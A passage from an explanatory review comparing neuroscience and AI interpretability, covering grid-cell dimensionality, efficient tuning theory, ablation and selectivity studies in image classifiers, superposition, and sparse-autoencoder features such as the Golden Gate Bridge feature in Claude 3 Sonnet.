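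### Grid cells: six dimensions or two

The study's preprint title described the representations as "high-dimensional", while the published title describes them as separable. The newer word is safer because researchers use "dimension" for several quantities that can differ for the same data. Suppose that four conditions lie along a line. A plane can separate them into two pairs in only one of the three possible ways. If small shifts move them off the line to form a long, thin tetrahedron, a plane can separate them in all three ways when there is no noise. The participation ratio, one of these quantities, is close to 1 in both cases.

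A larger disagreement is between embedding and intrinsic dimension. *Dimensionality* (Perich, 2026), an essay that calls the subject a possible red herring for neuroscience, illustrates it with a printed page folded into a paper crane. The crane takes up three dimensions, its embedding dimension, but locating a word on the page takes only two coordinates, its intrinsic dimension. A reader has to unfold the paper to read it. Principal component analysis reveals the shape of the crane, but recovering the page requires a nonlinear method.

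Perich's example from the brain is grid cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a triangular lattice. Researchers recorded hundreds of these cells while rats explored flat environments. The activity mostly occupied about six linear dimensions, but a nonlinear method revealed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two coordinates locate any point.

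The numbers six and two follow from a simple model of a grid cell, which adds up three waves of equal length at 60 degrees to one another:

r(x) = b + m·Σⱼ cos(kⱼ·(x − x₀)), with j = 1, 2, 3

Here x is the rat's position, x₀ is one of the places where the cell fires most, and each kⱼ sets the direction and spacing of a wave. Since cos(kⱼ·(x − x₀)) equals cos(kⱼ·x)·cos(kⱼ·x₀) + sin(kⱼ·x)·sin(kⱼ·x₀), every cell's rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the same six functions of position, a cosine and a sine for each wave. The population therefore needs six axes. But k₃ = k₂ − k₁, so the first two waves' phases determine the third. Each of those two phases returns to its starting value after one wavelength, so together they form a torus.

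An experimenter who examines these cells one at a time sees a set of lattices, each shifted by a different amount. The torus exists only in how the cells vary together. Someone who counts principal components finds six and might look for six variables, when the cells track two. The six axes still matter, because the way the torus is embedded in them determines what a linear decoder can read from the cells.

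Perich sees no contradiction between reports of high-dimensional and low-dimensional activity. Some recordings from mice suggest that nearly all the neurons are needed to capture the responses to stimuli, but this gives only the embedding dimension, the number of dimensions the activity spans. The activity could still lie on a lower-dimensional surface within that space. The number of dimensions also depends on the task. Many of the low estimates came from experiments in which the animals did little, such as reaching to a few targets, and motor cortex activity has more dimensions when monkeys move in more varied ways.

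### When an efficient code fixes its tuning curves

In the example with 1,000 cells, the geometry was the same whether or not the cells had clear preferences. But Dorrell and colleagues proved that the most efficient code sometimes allows only one set of tuning curves, which limits how much the cells' tuning can vary.

The first result concerns the whole population, which they describe with a table Q. Each entry in Q is the dot product of the population's states in two conditions. For many problems that combine a task with a penalty on activity and connections, they prove that finding the best Q is a convex problem, so any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best overall. An efficient population therefore has much less freedom in its geometry than one that merely performs the task.

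The second step is to find which tuning curves can produce the best Q. Populations of the same size with the same Q differ only by a rotation or reflection of activity space, and firing rates cannot be negative. Suppose two neurons fire at rates (10, 5) in condition A and (5, 10) in condition B. Rotating these states clockwise by 26.6 degrees gives (11.2, 0) and (8.9, 6.7). The dot product is still 100 and energy use is unchanged, but the second neuron now fires only in condition B. An experimenter would find two mixed cells in the original population and a cell with a clear preference in the rotated one, although the two populations are equally efficient.

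This freedom disappears if the states are spread out enough. The light and tone population without a resting rate is an example, because its four states are the corners of a square of side 10 with two sides on the axes. Dorrell and colleagues generalise this with an ellipse centred on the average state and just wide enough to touch zero on every neuron's axis. If the region spanned by the observed states contains at least one such ellipse, and the boundaries of the region and the ellipse meet only in the directions of the axes, the only permitted rotations or reflections are those that swap neurons. For the square, the ellipse is a circle of radius 5 around (5, 5).

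Dorrell and colleagues use this to explain why grid cells come in modules, each with its own lattice spacing, and why a cell belongs to one module instead of combining two. They tested pairs of hypothetical cells from different modules and found that the condition holds unless one lattice's frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. Earlier theories had concluded that efficient codes for position avoid such multiples, so an efficient brain should have separate modules.

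The theory can also predict which kinds of cell should exist. In the retina, ON cells fire more as a signal rises and OFF cells fire more as it falls. Dorrell and colleagues prove that for a signal I that is never negative, a single channel is more efficient than this split if

P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

where P(I = 0) is the probability that the signal is zero, and the angle brackets denote averages. For a signal that is zero part of the time and otherwise equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the threshold is about 43%. This would explain why the retina, whose signals are rarely zero, has both kinds of cell, while areas with sparser signals need not.

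A neuron with a fixed tuning curve may still respond to a mix of variables. A related theorem describes when this happens in a network that reconstructs its inputs. In the best code, each neuron responds to at most one variable if and only if the variables' joint values fill a sufficiently rectangular region, which roughly means that their extreme values occur together in every combination. Otherwise, some neurons respond to several variables. The two rat studies might therefore disagree partly because their tasks combined variables differently, although this is only a conjecture.

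The proofs assume that the population is efficient and has more neurons than there are data points. Checking the condition on the ellipse is often computationally intractable for large populations. The theorem is also of little use to an experimenter who has a tuning curve but no theory of what the brain area computes.

### An attempt to reconcile the camps

In August 2026, Fusi joined several researchers with different views of the neural code, including Nancy Kanwisher, known for her work on a face-selective brain region. *GAC update*, a conference poster (Khosla, Benna and colleagues, 2026), traces much of the disagreement to four sources. Terms such as "category selectivity" and "mixed selectivity" lack consistent definitions. Some terms describe single neurons, while others describe the geometry of populations. Many depend on the basis, meaning the variables that researchers choose to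 describe the responses. Many also lack a test that could prove them wrong.

They propose giving each term an exact definition and a signature to look for in data. Posani and colleagues' results show why this would help, since "the visual cortex has functional types" and "the visual cortex has highly separable activity" sound like rival claims but are both true of the same recordings. Even with better definitions, finding out whether the orbitofrontal cortex has types of cell would still require recording it during a task that varies confidence and reward, and applying the same null model as in the other areas.

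### Six errors of tuning analysis

Six errors recur in this history, and each can affect any unit to which researchers attach a meaning, including a learned feature.

1. Researchers study a biased sample of units. Liam Paninski, another senior author of the mouse study, told The Transmitter that single electrodes can miss quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. Fusi says in the Zuckerman Institute release that the field discarded neurons whose responses it could not understand. An explanation should come with the share of all units that it fits.

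2. They choose the variables in advance. A cell can look untuned because it tracks something nobody measured, or tuned to one variable because that variable changes together with another. A label needs testing on stimuli that separate it from the alternatives.

3. They take a response as evidence of use. Posani and colleagues could read nearly every grouping of conditions from nearly every region, but they did not silence any cells, and the mice cannot have needed all those groupings. Only an intervention shows whether the rest of the network depends on a unit.

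4. They treat a label as a property of the unit when it depends on the basis or the context. Rotating the axes can turn mixed units into selective ones, and motor cortex cells change their preferred directions between planning and moving. A stable label should survive a new context and a new choice of axes, or there should be a reason to prefer the original axes.

5. They leave out a null comparison. Clustering algorithms return clusters from a shapeless cloud, so a striking pattern means little until someone has run the same analysis on data that lack the proposed structure but share its simpler properties.

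6. They read units singly and lose the joint structure. No grid cell contains the torus, and in the prefrontal cortex a decoder could identify the task even after Rigotti and colleagues had removed every cell's average preference for it. Finding such structure requires an analysis of how units vary together.

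## 2014 to 2020: single units in image classifiers

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether a neuron's label is correct, because nobody knows exactly how the surrounding circuit works. In a computer system, researchers can record and silence every part, and in some systems they already know what each part does. Between 2014 and 2020, several groups used this access to test single-unit methods. Most of them worked on image classifiers, which are networks trained to name what a picture shows.

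### Transistors tuned to brightness

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run video games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviours, and counted a transistor's switch from off to on as a spike.

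They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clear peak. Yet none of the five whose curves they published is directly related to the brightness of that pixel. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game. If a stage with a dark screen also requires more additions, for example, a transistor in the adding circuit will appear tuned to darkness.

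They also removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two games, so an experimenter might call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". But these transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. An intervention shows only what the system depends on under the conditions tested. For example, if only one of the three games has to carry a digit while it starts up, removing a transistor from the carrying circuit would stop only that game, even though a fourth game might need the same circuit.

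Jonas and Kording also tried a population method, non-negative matrix factorisation. It rebuilds the activity of all the transistors from a few patterns in non-negative amounts, much as a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector from its dictionary. Some of the six patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables in the chip, but knowing about them does little to explain how it runs a program.

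The test has limits. The simulation covered only the start of each game. Engineers designed the chip with a single kind of element and no randomness, so it differs from anything that evolved or learned. Jonas and Kording themselves advise caution in generalising from processors to brains.

### Object detectors in scene classifiers

Trained networks at first seemed easier to interpret than the chip. In 2014, Bolei Zhou and colleagues trained a convolutional network to sort photographs by type of scene, such as bedroom or street. A convolutional network applies each small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of where a pattern occurs. Researchers usually treat each map as one unit. The training labels were only for scenes, but when people examined the image regions that most activated each unit, many units appeared to detect objects, such as beds or lamps. This makes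 sense, because a bed is good evidence that a photograph shows a bedroom.

Human judgements of this kind are slow and hard to compare between networks. In 2017, David Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced network dissection, which scores units automatically:

1. Collect images in which people have marked the pixels that show each of over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects.
2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images, and mark those positions.
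3. Compare the marked area M with the area L that shows a given concept, using the ratio of their overlap to their combined area: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.
4. Call the unit a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and label it with that concept.

This score improves on a list of top examples because it falls both when the unit is active away from lamps and when it misses lamps. But the cut-off is lenient. If a unit's marked area is 500 pixels, lamps cover 400 and the two share 35, the score is 35/865, just over the cut-off of 0.04. The unit counts as a lamp detector although 93% of its marked area lies elsewhere. The method also ignores all but the strongest activations and keeps only the best label, so it can miss a second meaning in a unit like the one researchers described in 2020, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

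Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes of a layer's activity space and scored the new directions in the same way. Far fewer of them counted as detectors of distinct concepts, so training had aligned something meaningful with the units' axes in that network. This result did not show whether the network used those units.

### Removing selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than unselective ones. They borrowed an index from neuroscience:

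selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average activity for all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for all the other classes scores 0.8.

An informative unit can have a low score. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit whose activity is always 10 for animals and 0 for vehicles separates the two groups perfectly, but its μrest is 5.6 and its selectivity only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the class. They found similar results.

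They ablated units by setting their activity to zero, then measured how much worse the network performed on new images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted the damage from removing it (rank correlation 0.095). In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.43, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no clear relation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, selective units were again no more important than the rest.

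The paper also linked ablation to generalisation, which is how well a network performs on examples outside its training data. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, which forced networks to memorise individual images. As they removed more units in random order, these networks lost accuracy on the training images faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with unshuffled labels, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. The researchers' explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so random ablation is more likely to remove units it relies on.

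These results concern how much a network relies on any single unit, whether selective or not. The evidence that selectivity itself harms generalisation is more indirect. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activity during training, made networks both less selective and more robust to ablation, but it changes many other things too. Morcos and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to units selective for features, such as curves, rather than whole classes.

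### When one ablation finds nothing

Suppose that two units always have the same output and the next layer needs only one of them. An experimenter who ablates one unit at a time will see no effect and conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would severely impair the network.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed neurons cumulatively, in order of how informative or selective they were. One layer of their CIFAR-10 networks had many redundant neurons. They had to remove about 250 of its 500 neurons, starting with the most informative, before the network lost its ability to classify, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

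When they ranked all the neurons in a network together, they reproduced the puzzling result from Morcos and colleagues that removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more harm than removing neurons at random. When they ranked the neurons in each layer separately, removing the informative ones usually did more harm.

This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. For example, two units in the first layer might have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them might lower accuracy by 6 and 8 points respectively. Two units in the second layer might have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, and removing them might lower accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but across all four, the more selective units seem to matter less because the second layer is both more selective and more redundant.

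The paradox cannot explain all of Morcos and colleagues' results, because they also analysed layers separately and still saw no positive relation in their convolutional networks. Two other differences between the studies may explain the rest. Morcos and colleagues correlated selectivity with the effect of removing one unit at a time, which redundancy can hide, and they trained those networks with batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues studied simpler, fully connected networks, and found only a weak relation when they used batch normalisation.

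They also point out that a search for selective units can miss units that matter. If the class is the XOR of two units, each unit alone may carry no information about the class, and the search would then discard both.

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) found a better guide than selectivity to a neuron's importance in translation models. They trained several models separately and ranked each neuron by how closely its activity matched that of some neuron in another model. Removing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, which scores translations against human ones. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by about half a point. A few neurons mattered far more than most, even though information was widely spread.

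To measure that spread, Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe to read each English word's part of speech from the translation model. It was 93.5% accurate with all the neurons, 89.1% with the most relevant tenth, and 80.6% with the least relevant tenth. However, choosing each word's most common part of speech is 91.6% accurate, so the probe may mostly have been recognising words. Their labels for single neurons also need care, because the ten words that most activated the "month" neuron included "presidential".

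Accuracy averaged over all classes can hide the effect of an ablation too. In a network with 200 equally common classes, a loss of 40 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Bau and two colleagues looked at each class separately. According to Amjad and colleagues' summary, removing the ten most informative units for a class from one layer of a scene classifier lowered the detection of that class by more than 40% on average. Removing a unit also did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction in activity space, though the difference in overall accuracy was small. Leavitt and Morcos add that the class that suffered was not always the one the unit preferred, and that other classes sometimes improved.

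### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show whether a finished network depends on a unit, but not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested the second question by adding selectivity to the training target:

loss = −Σ y_c·log(ŷ_c) − α·μ_SI

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, in which y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. μ_SI is the selectivity index from Morcos and colleagues, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The researchers set α. When it is negative, selective units raise the loss, so training suppresses them, and when it is positive, training encourages them.

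They trained 20 networks at each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, networks trained with the usual loss had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with the usual loss, but it fell below that level when selectivity was suppressed more strongly.

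On CIFAR-10, lower selectivity did not improve accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos could reduce mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only around two points.

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in both cases. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell even at the weakest setting tested, and dropped to about 25% at α = 5. When α had a magnitude of 2, the networks trained for low selectivity were about six points more accurate than those trained for high selectivity. Any strong extra term can hurt accuracy by competing with the main goal, but that does not explain such a large difference between the two directions.

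A network could satisfy the new term by rotating its activity, so that each class has its own direction but no single unit responds selectively to that class. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the rotation that made each layer as selective as possible. The maximum selectivity they found fell as the suppression grew stronger, so training had reduced selectivity, not just hidden it. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. This is unsurprising, because the network's output step has to tell the classes apart using weighted sums of the activity just before it.

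The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an image classifier does not need class-selective units. It is weaker evidence about selective directions that run across units, which sparse autoencoders are designed to find. It also does not test selectivity for simpler features, because an edge detector responds to nearly every class and the new term barely penalises it. In 2018, Jumpei Ukita found that removing orientation-selective units from early layers reduced accuracy more than removing unselective ones.

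### Hypotheses that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers had too often relied on striking pictures and tidy labels instead of tests. One of their examples is the saliency map, which is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. Other researchers had replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps looked convincing because they emphasised edges, which people also find important.

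Ferenc Huszár gave another example, about methods that compute the image that most activates a neuron. If a neuron responds to random noise, like the static on an old television, the computed image could be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a claim, starting with "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The prediction that such neurons exist could turn out to be false, but confirming it would not show whether the network uses them. Their strongest version predicts what happens when neurons are removed. If a network needs curve-selective neurons, removing them should lower its accuracy on round objects, and removing the more selective ones should lower it more. If the network instead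 relies on a direction for curves that runs across many neurons, removing that direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

This test is fair to both the single-neuron view and its main rival, and it resembles the causal tests that researchers later ran on learned features. But if a network has several copies of a curve detector, removing one may have no effect even though the network needs curve detectors, so the test works best on whole groups of units.

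### Editing units

The best evidence against a general distrust of single units came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020). They used network dissection on a scene classifier, then removed the units that mattered most for a given class. For "ski resort", these included detectors for snow and mountains. Removing the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units reduced the network's accuracy on ski resorts to near chance but hardly changed its accuracy over all scenes.

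They also edited a network that generates images. When they switched off its tree units, trees disappeared from pictures of churches and the network filled in what might be behind the trees. Switching on its door units added doors, but only where a door would make sense, such as on the wall of a building. Leavitt and Morcos had praised an earlier version of this work as a good example of how to test a unit's label, because it predicts what will change in the output.

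The two sets of results are compatible. Leavitt and Morcos showed that training can produce an accurate classifier with little class selectivity, while Bau and colleagues showed that an ordinary network depends on some units that people can interpret. Those interpretable units may have only modest class selectivity. A snow detector, for example, helps to recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to many classes were the easiest to interpret, and an index that measures preference for one class would tend to miss them.

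### Face units and face regions

Some regions of the human brain respond most to faces, bodies or scenes, and trained networks contain units that do the same. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested whether the resemblance goes further. They showed 35 trained networks the pictures that neuroscientists use to find these regions in brain scans, and picked out the units that responded much more to one category than to each of the others. All 35 networks had such units, but none of 20 untrained networks met the same standard for all three categories.

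They then compared the units' responses to 515 natural photographs with brain scans of eight people. After correction for noise, the average response of the face region in one person correlated at about 0.98 with that in another. For the best network, the correlation between its face units and the human face region was 0.32 lower, and the gaps for bodies and scenes were similar. The networks' face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces. The human scene region responded much less when a scene contained people, an effect that was weaker in the networks. Selecting units with a different set of test pictures also gave largely different units. The label "face-selective" therefore describes the result of one comparison and does not specify most of a unit's responses.

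The preprint's lesion test measured how well a network's activity predicts brain scans. Removing the category-selective units made little difference to these predictions, and using only those units made them worse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the preprint as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for the task. The lesion test does not support that claim, because it did not measure how well the damaged networks recognised anything.

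Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, measured recognition in networks that had learned from natural images without category labels. The networks still developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing each group of units caused a different selective deficit in recognition. A group of face units can therefore contribute to a network's recognition even if it matches the brain's face region poorly.

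## 2022 to 2025: superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers could switch trees and doors on and off in generated pictures because single units in those networks had recognisable meanings. Many neurons in language models have no such meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. From 2022, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that such neurons result from superposition. They then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the separate features that these neurons mix together.

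### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, and only two neurons to hold them. Each feature gets a direction of length one, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

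A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The state of the two neurons is the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, the network projects the state onto that feature's direction and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active features | State | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
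| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network reconstructs it without error, because the unwanted readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two are active, the network reconstructs each as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the output is the same as when none are active. Researchers call these errors interference.

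Whether this arrangement reduces error depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the others. A network that gives A and B an axis each and ignores C has an expected squared error of p, while the 120-degree arrangement has an expected squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The 120-degree arrangement therefore has the lower error when p is below about 0.46. Its error is 0.004 against 0.05 at p = 0.05, and 0.56 against 0.50 at p = 0.5. Without the ReLU, a single active feature would cause an error of 0.5, so the total for rare features would be about 1.5p, which is worse than ignoring C.

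The trained networks had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists sparse features and some tolerance for interference as the conditions for this, and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference.

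Real models have far more dimensions. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04, compared with 0.5 here, so one active feature barely affects the measured value of another. These small effects still add up when many features are active at once.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Neither neuron in the example has a single meaning. The first rises with A and falls with B or C, while the second rises with B and falls with C. Rotating the axes does not help, because two dimensions have only two axes for the three features. In the earlier light and tone example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees did restore a light neuron and a tone neuron.

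*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons and distributed representations, which people often confuse with it. A distributed representation stores a feature along a direction that runs across several neurons. Superposition requires more features than the layer has dimensions. The rotated light and tone population has polysemantic neurons and distributed representations but no superposition, so a single mixed neuron cannot prove that superposition is present.

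Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic even when superposition is impossible. Hoping to avoid superposition, they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. Training can favour such neurons because they can give a lower loss. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts are each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model predicts that word with certainty but must guess among three words in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

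This result led the group to stop trying to prevent the problem through model design and to decompose trained models instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains the idea by comparing a polysemantic network to a compressed version of a larger, sparser one in which each neuron stands for one concept. An SAE is meant to recover the neurons of that larger network.

### Dictionaries for a 512-neuron layer

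Before language models took their present form, researchers had already applied sparse coding to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) review this work in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In a 2012 study, a measure of how well people could interpret the vectors' dimensions rose from 46% for an ordinary compressed code to 92% for a sparse, non-negative one.

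Bricken and colleagues first studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest model they did not understand. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from that layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 in detail. They chose SAEs over stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes because they worried that the stronger ones might extract features the model itself could not access. An SAE's encoder has roughly the same form as the model's own layer, so it should be about as able to separate features.

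One feature responded to Arabic script. They checked it as follows:

1. Specificity: Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.
2. Sensitivity: The correlation between the feature and an automatic test for Arabic script was 0.74. The feature often missed the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active instead.
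3. Effect: Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model produce Arabic script.
4. Comparison with neurons: The neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part.

An experimenter who examined the neurons one by one would almost certainly have missed Arabic script. However, the researchers chose this feature because a computer can easily recognise the script.

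For a broader test, one of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The researchers divided each unit's range of activation into 11 intervals and sampled evenly from them, to avoid judging units only by their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features, above the 8 they regarded as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, which meant that the scorer could not guess what the typical neuron represented. Given a written explanation of each unit, a language model predicted which words the unit would promote with 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. Weak activations fitted the explanations less well than strong ones.

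The researchers also fed the dictionary's reconstruction of the layer back into the model to measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured. On a scale where deleting the layer scores 0% and leaving it intact scores 100%, the 4,096 features scored 79% and the largest dictionary scored 94.5%. These scores cover the whole dictionary, including features that nobody can explain.

There is also no single correct level of detail. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for data that decodes to ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

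### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model:

| Features in the dictionary | Share never active in 10 million tokens |
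|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% |

The largest dictionary had only about 12 million working features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested its specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages that activated it on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations almost always came from references to the bridge, while weaker ones also came from other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

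Sensitivity, or how reliably the feature responds to references to the bridge, was harder to measure because it would have required an unbiased sample of all the ways to refer to the bridge. The feature passed a basic check using the multilingual descriptions. But a feature can be specific without being sensitive. For example, one that responded only to photographs of the bridge at sunset would score well on specificity and still miss most references.

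In the steering test, the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labelled the feature using only the passages that activated it, so the test checked a new prediction about how it would affect the output. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the result is clearer evidence of what the feature can do to the output than of what it does in everyday use.

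The researchers tested one feature that they had labeled as representing errors in code. It was active when a variable name was misspelled in Python, C or Scheme, but not for the same misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they made its activation strongly negative on faulty code, Claude gave the answer that the code would have produced without the fault.

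Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the SAE's features simply matched individual neurons. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Random features again scored higher than random neurons on automated tests of interpretability and specificity.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the text. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Several broader features can still together identify a concept that has no feature of its own, as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would for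 New York City.

### Later kinds of SAE

Both studies penalised the sum of the feature activations, which makes every active feature too small. If a feature should have the value 10, the SAE minimises (10 − z)² + αz, where z is the value it assigns and α is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at z = 10 − α/2, so with α = 2 the result is 9. Several later designs avoid this. TopK SAEs, which Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used, have no such penalty. JumpReLU SAEs leave an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and set it to zero otherwise. Matryoshka SAEs address feature splitting by training nested dictionaries, in which the first few features must reconstruct the model's activations on their own before the others add detail.

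Other designs change what the dictionary has to reconstruct. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Barez and colleagues explain in their survey that this bridges the layer's nonlinear step, which makes transcoders useful for tracing how features interact. A crosscoder uses one dictionary for several layers, so a feature that persists through the model does not need a separate entry in each.

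### Mixing to compute and mixing to compress

He and colleagues list mixed selectivity in the brain and polysemanticity in AI models as an issue the two fields share, but the explanations differ. Fusi and his colleagues argue that a neuron that responds to a mixture is useful because it lets a simple readout solve problems such as XOR. In the theory of superposition, a mixture is a drawback of fitting many features into few neurons, and anyone who wants to understand the network should undo it.

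Superposition should produce a different kind of mixture from the one found in the prefrontal cortex. It adds features together, so before any nonlinear step each neuron has linear mixed selectivity, which doesn't help solve an XOR. Klindt and colleagues tested for this addition in a trained image network by adding its activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, then comparing the sum with its activity for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the sum matched the activity for the combined picture better than the activity for the separate pictures did. The raw pixels showed no such match. In the prefrontal cortex, by contrast, a decoder could still read the task after Rigotti and colleagues removed the additive part of every cell's response.

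The two theories also make different predictions about what a neuron should mix. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, such as different languages, and the neuron closest to the Arabic feature did respond to several languages. Fusi's theory predicts mixtures of variables that occur together and that the animal must combine, such as a picture and a rule. Giving a network more neurons should reduce the mixing if it serves only to save space, but the mixing should remain if the network uses it to compute.

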